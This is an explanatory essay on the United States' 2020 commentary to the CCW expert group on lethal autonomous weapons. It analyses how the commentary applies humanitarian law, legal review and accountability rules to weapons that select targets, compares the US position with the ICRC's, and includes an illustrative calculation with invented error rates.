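# The 2020 US Commentary on the Guiding Principles for Autonomous Weapons

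## What is the 2020 US commentary, and why was it written?

The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* is an eleven-page paper, dated 1 September 2020, in which the United States set out its views on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for a group of government experts in Geneva. LAWS are, roughly, weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The group had no agreed definition in 2020, and the United States did not offer one in the paper. The paper comments on each of eleven short principles that states had endorsed in 2019, and under five of them it proposes wording for the group to adopt.

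The commentary is a statement of the US position and binds nobody, including the United States. It has no named author and did not create new US law or Pentagon policy. If the Geneva group had adopted the proposed wording, the result would still have been a recommendation to governments. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, numbered seven working papers for the group in 2020, and the commentary is not among them. It filed some earlier commentaries, including Germany's, as "national reports" with no document number.

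### The Geneva talks and the eleven principles

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary ones, through separate protocols. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 125 states parties to the CCW. The parties began informal talks on LAWS in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued them since 2017. Any party may send a delegation to the GGE, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may also take part. The GGE's mandate is to explore and agree on possible recommendations about LAWS. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that governments deliberately left this mandate broad because they still held very different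 views of the problem after three years of informal talks.

The GGE decides by consensus, which in practice means unanimity. Acheson (2019) complained in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, that a handful of states could use the rule to block work that most delegations wanted. The rule let the United States block a text it disliked, but its own proposals needed the agreement of Russia and of the many governments that wanted a treaty.

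In August 2018 the GGE agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Delegations affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). A year later the group dropped the word "possible" and added a principle on human-machine interaction. The new principle became (c), and the ones after it moved down a letter. The legal review of new weapons, for example, was (d) in 2018 and has been (e) since. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles in November 2019, according to the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the French text of their meeting's report.

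Governments and campaigners disagreed about what the guiding principles amounted to. France and Germany presented them as a political declaration. The non-profit Article 36 objected in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that this let the two states argue they had kept an earlier promise, even though the text had not changed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 160 non-governmental organisations, argued in its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) that the principles could guide the deliberations but not provide their structure or outcome. The United States was more positive, calling the principles a foundation for the GGE's future work and adding that they can guide states as they develop and use the technology.

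The table summarizes each principle and shows what the United States added to it. IHL is international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

| | Principle, in short | What the United States added |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, LAWS included | Comment and 3 draft conclusions |
| (b) | Humans stay responsible for decisions on using weapons, across a weapon's whole life cycle | Comment and 8 conclusions |
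| (c) | Human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law; its quality and extent depend on context and on the weapon | Comment and 1 conclusion, with 3 measures |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command | Comment and 2 conclusions, each a list of practices |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Comment and 7 good practices |
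| (f) | States should consider physical and cyber security, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons | Comment |
| (g) | Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, development, testing and deployment | Comment |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL | Comment and 5 examples |
| (i) | Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human | Comment |
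| (j) | CCW measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology | Comment |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework, balancing military necessity and humanitarian considerations | Comment |

Several of the principles are very general. Principle (c) lists factors that affect human-machine interaction but sets no standard for how much is enough. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted with approval Article 36's description of the principle as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". The principles still needed to be explained in practical terms, and in 2020 the chair of the GGE asked states to try.

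### The chair's request and a disrupted year

Delegations had already discussed how to "operationalize" the principles through national implementation and international cooperation, as the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) shows. Ambassador Janis Karklins of Latvia, who chaired the GGE in 2020, made this a formal exercise by inviting commentaries or working papers on the "operationalization of the guiding principles at the national level". Karklins also asked states for recommendations on the "normative and operational framework" for LAWS, meaning the rules and practices the GGE might recommend. The invitation had gone out by 20 May 2020, the date on the Campaign's reply.

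By then the pandemic had disrupted the CCW parties' plan to hold two GGE sessions that year, on 22–26 June and 10–14 August. The June session did not take place, and the written commentaries became a way to continue the discussion. In SIPRI's chapter on 2020, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun describes a dispute over how to proceed. France and the United States, with most other states, favoured online or hybrid meetings. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela were among those that objected, citing time differences and gaps in technology, and Russia wanted to wait until delegates could meet in person.

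The GGE held a hybrid session from 21 to 25 September, which Russia did not attend. Each delegation could send one person into the room, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic*, and others followed online. Human Rights Watch counted delegates from 56 of the 125 parties. A second session, planned for 2–6 November, did not take place. Ljupcho Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who had led the talks in 2019, replaced Karklins as chair before the September session and wrote to delegations in that role on 27 August.

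The United States dated its commentary a month after the deadline, which was 1 August according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Israel's and Italy's were also late, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates both 31 August. The delay probably mattered little, because the US paper was ready three weeks before the September session, and on the opening day the US delegation urged others to read it.

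Counts of the replies differ. Bruun counts 23 commentaries and working papers, from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations. Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' weapons*, a paper for Article 36, counts 30 commentaries and working papers from states. Reaching Critical Will lists 28 commentaries, including those from the Campaign and the Red Cross, and lists three working papers separately. Some of the difference must come from what each count included. For instance, nine states signed one joint commentary, and some of them also wrote their own.

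### What the United States did with the request

The commentary restates each principle, explains in a paragraph or two how the United States interprets it, and then, for (a) to (e), sets out numbered points for the GGE to consider. It labels these points "draft conclusions" under (a), "conclusions" under (b), (c) and (d), and "good practices" under (e). There are 21 in all, many with sub-points, and the longest and most detailed come under (a). The drafting shows some haste in (d), where the accountability proposals are introduced as conclusions "on human-machine interaction", a phrase evidently left over from (c).

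Karklins had asked about the national level, but the United States wrote mostly about what the GGE should do next. Under principle (a), it wanted the group to clarify what IHL requires when militaries use autonomous functions. Under (b), the group should spell out how established principles of state and individual responsibility apply, and under (c) and (d) it should work out good practices. The United States also asked for a fuller catalogue of risks and ways to reduce them under (g), and under (h) for a catalogue of ways the technology could protect civilians, such as munitions that destroy or disable themselves. On this reading, "operationalizing" the principles is largely work for the GGE, and the United States had already drafted much of it in the commentary.

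That was a fair reading of at least part of the request, which asked for recommendations. It also fitted the GGE's instructions from the CCW parties, which were to produce consensus recommendations by the treaty's review conference in 2021, with the option of developing the principles further. The United States' *Opening Statement* (2020) to the September session invoked this task, describing the commentary as a series of recommendations "for the GGE to consider for adoption" in six areas: the requirements of IHL, state and individual responsibility, accountability, human-machine interaction, legal review, and uses of the technology that strengthen IHL.

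This approach also had a policy reason. Bruun places the United States, with Australia and the United Kingdom, among the states that considered existing IHL sufficient for LAWS, and among those that thought a new binding treaty would be counterproductive. A government with these views needs the talks to produce something other than a treaty, and the GGE could do that by explaining existing law and collecting good practice. A similar proposal before the group in 2019 called for a non-binding document that would compile the applicable law and list good practices, modeled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies.

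The United States also wanted the work to stay in the GGE. Principle (k) calls the CCW "an appropriate framework", while the US comment calls the GGE "the appropriate multilateral forum" because it includes states with relevant practice, lets them send military, legal and technical experts, and writes its reports by consensus. The comment on principle (j), which protects peaceful uses of autonomous technology, shifts the wording in a similar way. It starts with driverless cars and surgery but ends by arguing that use for "defensive or other beneficial purposes" should go unhindered, which would include many military uses.

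In the US account, the principles depend on one another, and work on (a) comes first. If the GGE explains how IHL applies to autonomous functions, states can carry out better legal reviews under (e) and use them to examine human-machine interaction under (c) and risks under (g). The US delegation repeated the point in its 21 September statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), and added that human responsibility, principle (b), also depends on understanding IHL.

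### US practice, and the sources behind the paper

The commentary contains little about how the United States itself handles autonomous weapons, and mentions US practice in three places. A footnote under (c) says that the proposed measures on testing, training and clear user interfaces reflect US practice and Pentagon policy. Under (e), the United States reports a "robust practice" of legal reviews, which check, before a state fields a weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. It adds that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires such reviews, and does not regard that article as customary law. Under (f), it quotes a Pentagon rule on safeguards against tampering and loss of control. The commentary names no American weapon, describes no particular review and gives no figures. Its examples elsewhere are generic,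 such as active protection systems that shoot down incoming projectiles.

The Pentagon policy is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023; the commentary cites the version updated in May 2017. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its main requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

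For detail, the United States mostly refers to five working papers that it gave the GGE between 2017 and 2019. Two from November 2017, on autonomy in weapon systems and the characteristics of LAWS, appear only in the opening footnote. The examples under (h) come from a March 2018 paper on humanitarian benefits, and the commentary on (c) draws on an August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction. (The footnote misdates the August paper to 2019, though its UN document number is from 2018.) The United States builds its conclusions under (a) around three uses of autonomy from a March 2019 paper on implementing IHL.

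Those conclusions rest on three basic rules of IHL. Distinction means that parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to reduce civilian harm, such as giving a warning or monitoring the weapon while it operates. A weapon that nobody could use in keeping with distinction and proportionality is "inherently indiscriminate", and any use of it is unlawful. These rules were written for people making decisions, and the United States insists under (i) that the rules still bind people and states, not machines.

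## How does the commentary apply the law of war to weapons that select their own targets?

Principle (a) states that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons systems, but it does not specify what a commander must do to comply. The United States addresses this by distinguishing three ways people use a weapon's autonomous functions: to hit a target that a person has chosen, to inform a person's decision about what to strike, and to select targets that the person did not know of when activating the weapon. For each, it offers a draft conclusion that the use can be consistent with IHL under certain conditions.

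These uses come from a 2019 US working paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which includes many of the examples the commentary lacks. The United States drew them from past practice and conceded in a footnote that militaries might find new uses that fit none of them.

The US military may class the same missile as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. *Characterization of the systems under consideration*, a US statement to the GGE on 22 September 2020, describes a missile that can recognize enemy tanks. If an operator picks out a particular tank and fires at it, the missile is classed as semi-autonomous. It is classed as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds. The operator then knows much less about what it will hit.

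### Hitting a chosen target

Draft conclusion 1 covers the simpler way of firing the missile. In the 2019 paper's example, an operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires the missile, which compares the radar emissions it detects with an onboard library of signatures and then steers itself to the target. The United States argues that the legal analysis is almost the same as for a "dumb" missile, because a person still chose the target. The main limit is that the autonomous function must not make the weapon inherently indiscriminate.

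This use causes little dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL, does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already defined. This view appears in its current legal position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Conclusion 1 also covers a chosen "target group", but the United States does not explain how large or scattered a group can be before the missile is, in effect, finding its own targets.

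### Informing a decision

Draft conclusion 2 concerns machines that inform human decisions. A counter-battery radar, for example, tracks incoming shells back to the gun that fired them, and people use the result to direct return fire. In the US view, IHL generally allows such tools, but commanders must still assess the available information in good faith.

The harder question is when a commander may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. The United States answers that this must be compatible with the duty to exercise "due regard" to reduce the risk of harm to civilians, and it names three factors:

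- how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones (false positives);
- whether the commander gives the machine's assessment appropriate weight relative to other information, such as intelligence reports;
- how urgent the decision is.

The 2019 paper gives two extreme examples of relying on a machine's assessment. Doing so seems reasonable in combat if the machine has a very low rate of false positives and intelligence supports its assessment. It seems unreasonable if false positives are common, the context contradicts the assessment and there is time to check. All three factors favor the same conclusion within each example, so neither helps much with a mixed case, such as when the machine is accurate but nobody can corroborate its assessment in time. Urgency is hard to weigh because a commander under fire has a better excuse for relying on the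 machine but less chance of noticing its mistake.

### Selecting unknown targets

Draft conclusion 3 is the most contentious, because it covers weapons that attack targets nobody specifically intended to hit. One example is an active protection system, which a crew switches on in case someone fires at their vehicle. Another, from the 2019 paper, is a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass.

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States argued that people can comply with the law of war through the way they use such a weapon, for instance by confining it to a particular area. It said they do not have to program the weapon to judge whether a target is a military objective.

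Conclusion 3 gives commanders two ways to satisfy the requirement of distinction. They can use the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, as a mountain pass may be because of its location. Or they can intend to attack a type of target that is a military objective, such as incoming projectiles, provided the weapon is reliable enough to direct force against them. The United States requires this reliability only for the second option. If a civilian drives through the pass, protection has to come from the rules on proportionality and precautions.

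The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes tighter limits. It would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, may be civilian again by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier can within seconds surrender or be wounded too badly to fight, and a sensor may not register the change. The US conclusions under guiding principle (a) discuss harm to civilians but never mention surrendering or wounded soldiers.

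Conclusion 3 lists five kinds of information on each side of the proportionality judgment. Items in the same row of the table are not specifically related to each other.

| Expected civilian harm | Expected military advantage |
|---|---|
| Presence of civilians or civilian objects where and when the weapon will operate | Threat to the adversary's military objectives |
| Performance of the weapon in selecting and engaging military objectives | Contribution to the security of the operating forces |
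| Risk to civilians when the weapon strikes a military objective | Diversion of enemy resources and attention |
| Incidence of military objectives in the area | Effect on the movement of enemy forces |
| Effectiveness of precautions | Support for military strategies and operational plans |

The entries on the right are broad, since almost any deployment supports some operational plan. The United States does keep the legal requirement that the military advantage be "concrete and direct". The ICRC reads those words as excluding speculative gains, and adds that the advantage may shrink as the battle changes between the weapon's activation and its strike.

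Commanders must also take feasible precautions. The United States gives three examples: warnings, for example to civilian aircraft or ships; monitoring the weapon while it operates; and mechanisms that destroy or disable munitions, such as one that sinks a torpedo if it misses. The 2019 paper states that this duty applies even when the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

### An example with invented figures

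The table lists weapon performance and the incidence of military objectives separately, and a calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose a weapon detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. It examines each vehicle in an area once and selects every one it classifies as a tank.

| Vehicles in the area | Tanks selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
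|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 990 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 100 tanks, 10 civilian vehicles | 95 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

These figures are averages. The weapon is equally accurate in both areas, but in the first it selects slightly more civilian vehicles than tanks. A commander can therefore learn little from a test score alone. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for the first area to have the same ratio of mistakes to tanks as the second. It would usually be easier to send the weapon somewhere else or wait for the traffic to clear.

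A longer mission also gives the weapon more chances to make a mistake. If it examined every vehicle in the first area ten times, with an independent 1% chance of error each time, it would select about 95 civilian vehicles. Real errors would probably not be independent, since a truck that looks like a tank once may do so again.

The example also shows that the United States and the ICRC differ over what the commander has to judge. The United States includes the weapon's performance in the proportionality assessment, which suggests that a commander may weigh expected mistakes against the advantage of the whole deployment. The 2019 paper adds that activating a weapon might not by itself be an "attack". The ICRC treats each strike on a target the weapon selects as an attack that begins at activation. In its view, users must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike will comply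 with IHL, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

In the ICRC's view, using the weapon among the 990 civilian vehicles would be an indiscriminate attack regardless of the military advantage, because the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. The United States could reach the same result by finding the weapon too unreliable for that area. The second area is harder to judge because the weapon has roughly a 10% chance of selecting at least one of the ten civilian vehicles, and neither the United States nor the ICRC states what probability would be too high.

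### Legal review before use

Commanders can make these judgments only if someone has measured how the weapon performs. Legal review, the subject of principle (e), is one point at which a state can check this. The United States, which does not consider itself bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, calls such reviews a good practice and proposes seven more specific ones:

1. Consult legal advisers regularly during development or acquisition, and review modifications and significantly different new uses.
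2. Fit the advice to the stage of the project, with early advice to influence the design and a formal opinion at the end.
3. Consider the state's international obligations, including bans on specific types of weapon, and whether the intended or expected uses can comply.
4. Consider whether the weapon is illegal in all circumstances, for instance because it is inherently indiscriminate. A comparison with existing lawful weapons may help.
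5. Advise developers to consider ways of reducing the likelihood of civilian harm.
6. Make sure that reviewers understand the weapon's likely effects in different settings, through realistic testing.
7. Share good practices, or reviews of particular weapons, where secrecy and commercial restrictions allow.

Under the first practice, a review of the anti-tank missile that considered only shots at a chosen tank would not cover sending the missile to find its own target, and the new use would require another review. The United States had warned in 2019 that a weapon designed for one of the three uses could cause unanticipated problems in another.

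The fourth is easy to pass on its own, since it only requires that people could use the weapon lawfully in at least one setting. The third partly makes up for this by covering the uses a state actually expects. The result of the suggested comparison with existing weapons also depends heavily on which weapon the reviewer picks. The United States cites anti-tank mines as evidence that people can lawfully use a weapon without intending to hit a specific tank. The ICRC also treats mines as simple autonomous weapons, but emphasizes their unacceptable humanitarian consequences, which led states to restrict mines and many to ban anti-personnel mines.

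There is a good argument for doing much of this work early. The United States pointed out in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that engineers may program in advance how an autonomous weapon will respond in combat, so they can consider targeting questions while designing it.

### The claimed benefits for civilians

Under principle (h), the United States argues that autonomy can also make compliance with IHL easier, and lists five ways of reducing risks to civilians. The working paper behind the list, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), gives examples of each:

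- **Self-destruction, deactivation or neutralization:** anti-aircraft rounds can destroy themselves in flight, so that those that miss do less damage when they come down.
- **Awareness of civilians:** AI can help analysts search hours of surveillance video.
- **Predicting effects:** planning software can estimate collateral damage in minutes, where the work once took hours or days.
- **Automated targeting:** more accurate munitions allow militaries to fire fewer of them and use smaller warheads.
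- **Less need for immediate self-defence:** robots can scout for ambushes, and automated guns can shoot down incoming mortar rounds, which gives troops more time to decide how to respond.

The examples are plausible, but most do little to support the use of weapons that find their own targets. Software that searches video is not a weapon. The paper's best-known case is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of US sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That shows the value of guidance, but people chose the target. The automated guns are closer to the disputed use, as is a US bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles. The paper does not estimate how many civilian casualties any of these systems has prevented.

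The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020) nonetheless told the GGE that past practice "demonstrates" that advances in autonomy can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk of civilian casualties. The 2019 paper suggests that using an autonomous weapon might even be a precaution that a commander should take, if the weapon would be more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. That follows if the commander would otherwise have used the mines or artillery, but the argument is weaker if the new weapon enables an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

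### Are some systems too unpredictable to use lawfully?

All the US conditions assume that someone can estimate what the weapon will do. The ICRC's main objection is that nobody can predict what some systems will do. According to its later position on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2022), its July 2020 commentary on the guiding principles proposed limits on predictability, types of target, duration and area of operation, and situations of use. It also proposed requirements for human supervision.

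In its current position paper, the ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, they cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC is particularly concerned about opaque systems, machine-learning systems that change after activation, and complex swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. It would prohibit unpredictable systems and those that target people, but not all autonomous weapons, as its representative Gisel stressed in an Al-Monitor report (2026).

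The United States replied to this kind of objection at the September 2020 session, after several delegations had called LAWS inherently unpredictable. In the statement that included the missile example, it asked them to consider whether they were concerned about the weapon itself or about "assumptions about how those weapon systems would be used". It pointed to its draft conclusions under (a) as an attempt to show how people could use such weapons consistently with IHL.

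This is a good reply for a weapon whose performance is stable and well tested. The invented weapon is much more dangerous among 990 civilian vehicles than among ten, and a commander who knows its error rates can take that into account when deciding whether to use it. The ICRC accepts part of the point, noting that militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

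The reply is much weaker when nobody knows the error rates. If a system keeps learning after activation, the 1% error rate that testers measured may be wrong an hour later, and that instability is a characteristic of the weapon. Even if a system does not learn, its error rate is harder to know in combat, because an enemy will try to deceive its sensors or interfere with its software. A commander could still avoid civilian harm by using an unpredictable weapon only where there are no civilians, but would then be relying on the area being empty and the weapon staying inside it.

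The US conditions would exclude many of the systems that worry the ICRC. A weapon with unknown performance can hardly meet the requirement of "sufficient reliability", and reviewers could not gain the understanding of its likely effects that the sixth good practice calls for. The 2019 paper also says that a weapon that erratically attacked civilian objects would appear to be inherently indiscriminate.

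The US and the ICRC differ more over what makes a weapon inherently indiscriminate. The US asks whether people could ever use it lawfully, while the ICRC asks whether they could do so in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A weapon that is safe only in an empty desert could pass the US test but fail the ICRC's if its owner also expected to use it near towns.

The ICRC's demand for explanation is also questionable. A targeting system might perform consistently in extensive tests even if nobody could explain each of its choices. Under the factors the United States lists, a commander could give weight to those results, while the ICRC would prohibit the system if its effects could not be sufficiently explained. IHL does not obviously require that prohibition. Commanders already rely on estimates, including software forecasts of collateral damage, and the ICRC does not show why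 a well-supported probability could never be enough. Its case is stronger for swarms and systems that keep learning, because test results may not reliably predict how they will behave.

By August 2026 the ICRC supported a draft GGE provision closer to the US framing of the problem. The provision would prohibit the *use* of LAWS where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires. The ICRC called it essential, along with a separate requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A state could accept the prohibition without agreeing that any type of autonomous weapon is inherently unlawful, though it would still have to decide how much evidence of predictability is enough.

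## Who is responsible, and how much human judgment does the commentary require?

Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target. Under principle (b), humans remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The United States proposes eight conclusions about what this means in law. Most restate general rules and add that the rules also apply to LAWS.

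### States, individuals and machines

Conclusions 1 and 2 concern states. A state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, a rule the United States adapted from the International Law Commission's draft articles on state responsibility. A state is also responsible for the acts of its armed forces, including their use of LAWS, so it cannot escape liability on the grounds that a machine selected the target.

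Under Conclusions 3 to 5, individual designers, developers, officials who authorize a purchase or deployment, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions "governed by IHL". Using a machine does not legally excuse any of them. Their duties may depend on their role and authority. For example, an operator with no say in where a weapon is sent would not normally be responsible for that choice.

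The words "governed by IHL" could limit this a good deal. They clearly cover a commander's decision to attack, but may not cover an engineer's choice of training data, made in peacetime, years before anyone uses the weapon. The United States does not explain which design decisions it means.

Conclusion 6 requires others to judge a decision by the information available at the time, not by what emerges later. If a commander relies on tests that put a weapon's error rate at 1%, and investigators later find that the rate is 10% in fog, the commander has not broken the law merely because the figure was wrong. This is fair to commanders, but poor testing can then reduce their responsibility.

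Conclusion 8 adds that militaries' positive duties to protect civilians still apply when they use LAWS. The United States would assess these duties in light of the general practice of states, including common professional standards. There may be little practice to go by for a new kind of weapon, and the states that field it first will create most of that practice.

Under principle (i), the United States explains why all these duties fall on people and states. IHL does not impose obligations on machines, so a "smart" weapon can no more violate it than a "dumb" one. Machines are also not "intervening moral agents", so a person who uses a weapon remains responsible even when the weapon selected the target. The United States also gives a technical reason to avoid describing machines in human terms: people may misjudge what the machines can do.

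### Accountability inside the armed forces

Under principle (d), the United States lists five general practices for enforcing responsibility: a clear chain of command, a system of military law and discipline, procedures for reporting incidents, investigations or other reviews, and punishment where appropriate.

Three more practices concern the weapons themselves. Militaries should test them rigorously and train people to understand their likely effects. They should set standards for responsible use through procedures and doctrine. They should also follow those standards and avoid unauthorized uses or modifications.

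The standards are useful because a state can enforce them under its own law. If the rules for a loitering missile forbid using it near a town, the state can punish a commander who does so without having to prove a war crime. But each state writes its own rules, and lax rules would give little protection.

### When nobody intended the harm

Conclusion 7, the least favorable to victims, states that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or equipment malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". The words "as such" imply that there could still be a violation if, for example, the commander knew about the fault or skipped a feasible precaution.

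The objection is that there may be nobody responsible when a weapon selects a target nobody meant to hit. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a missile to attack tanks in an area that intelligence reports describe as free of civilians. The missile has passed realistic tests, the crew is well trained and nobody ignores a warning, but the missile destroys a bus.

The commander's decision was reasonable on the information available, and the engineers made no obvious mistake. If the strike was an accident rather than a wrongful act, conclusion 1 does not make the state responsible either. Conclusion 2 is broader, but it applies only "in accordance with applicable international law", and the United States proposes no duty to compensate victims. Perhaps nobody is legally responsible for the deaths, even though everyone was responsible for their own decisions.

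The United States had rejected the idea of an accountability gap in its 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction. It argued that personnel are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they use, even if they do not control it manually. This is a good answer when a commander ignores a known error rate or sends the weapon somewhere unsuitable. An autonomous weapon could also kill people when nobody has done anything wrong, but this problem is not unique to autonomy, since an artillery shell with a faulty fuse can do the same.

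The answer is less convincing for mistakes that are a normal part of a weapon's performance. If tests showed that a weapon mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, it has not malfunctioned when it attacks one of them. The commander should have considered such mistakes beforehand under the rules on proportionality and precautions. The United States does not specify whether they count as "accidents", so a government could use conclusion 7 to excuse harm it had good reason to expect.

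Investigations could help separate accidents from violations, but the practices under (d) cover only incidents "involving potential violations". If officials assume too early that a strike was an accident, they may never open an investigation to check.

### Testing, training and safeguards

The United States has more to propose on preventing unintended strikes. It concludes under (c) that weapons should carry out the intent of commanders and operators to comply with IHL, and it recommends testing, training and clear interfaces. A footnote attributes these measures to Directive 3000.09. The 2018 paper quotes the directive by paragraph, so readers can match the commentary to the version then in force, the 2012 text as updated in 2017.

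| Commentary | Closest provision of the directive |
|---|---|
| (c) Avoid unintended engagements | 1.a: minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to them |
| (c) Engineer and test weapons so that they perform as anticipated | 4.a.(1)(a): weapons must "function as anticipated"; Enclosure 3, 1.b.(3): assess novel systems under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
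| (c) Establish training, doctrine and procedures | 4.a.(1); Enclosure 3, 1.b.(4): senior officials check that these are adequate before fielding novel systems |
| (c) Certify that operators have been trained | Enclosure 4, 8.a.(5) |
| (c) Provide interfaces that operators can understand, with feedback and clear ways to turn functions on and off | 4.a.(3), in almost the same words |
| (d) Use weapons in line with training and doctrine | Enclosure 4, 10.a |
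| (f) Guard against tampering and loss of control | 4.a.(2)(a), which the United States quotes |
| (g) Assess and reduce risks | None cited; Enclosure 3, 1.b.(3) is close, because it relates testing to the possible consequences of failure |

Some of these rules are based on experience. The 2018 paper cites studies of Patriot missile batteries that accidentally shot down friendly aircraft and argues that better training and adherence to procedures can prevent such mistakes.

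The United States left some of the directive's more demanding rules out of its proposals. One required testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex environments. Another required senior officials to review weapons that used autonomy in new ways, before formal development and again before fielding. A third required a weapon to stop or seek further input from an operator if it could not complete an attack within the intended time. This last rule is important because circumstances can change after a commander authorizes an attack. If the two sides have since agreed to a ceasefire, even hitting the authorized target may be an "unintended engagement".

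The comments on (f) and (g) are less detailed. Principle (f) also mentions proliferation and acquisition by terrorists, but the United States says nothing specific about either. Under (g), it explains that risk assessments help developers weigh benefits against risks, adjust a design as research proceeds and teach commanders a weapon's limitations. It does not suggest what level of risk should stop a project.

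The United States wanted the GGE to produce a catalogue of risks, and the 2012 directive could have provided a start. The Federation of American Scientists, a US non-profit, quotes the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks.

The United States changed its approach when it proposed good practices to the GGE in 2020. In 2018 it had said that codifying best practices for human-machine interaction was "impractical" because new technology might soon make them obsolete. The 2020 measures are general enough to reduce that risk.

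### What are "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

The commentary never uses the directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its only link to the phrase is the footnote under (c), which cites the directive and the 2018 paper. The omission is clearest in the rule on certifying operators. The directive says their training must enable them to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, while the commentary says it must enable them to operate the weapon "in accordance with applicable rules".

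The 2018 paper explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. The paper's main example is defence against incoming missiles. Systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can react much faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be more appropriate there.

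The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. Conversely, automating basic tasks can give the operator more time to understand the situation. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system briefly takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

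The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the standard as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On this reading, a commander might exercise enough judgment before activation by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

### Judgment or control?

Many governments and campaigners wanted the GGE to adopt "meaningful human control" instead. The US delegation told the GGE on 21 September, in its statement on agenda item 5(a), *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), that IHL does not require "human control" as such. In the delegation's view, the law's purpose is to ensure that people use weapons consistently with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control is only one possible way to achieve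 that.

Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, took the opposite view later in the session, calling "control" a stronger and broader term than "judgment". It told delegates that at least three-quarters of states had put human control at the centre of the discussion and treated it as necessary to meet both legal and moral requirements. But states could use the term without agreeing on what it required or whether existing law already demanded it.

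Human Rights Watch divided control into three kinds of components:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the system and the environment in which it will work.
- **Technological:** the weapon is reliable and predictable, relays relevant information and allows a person to intervene after activation.
- **Operational:** there are limits on where and when the weapon operates and what it can target.

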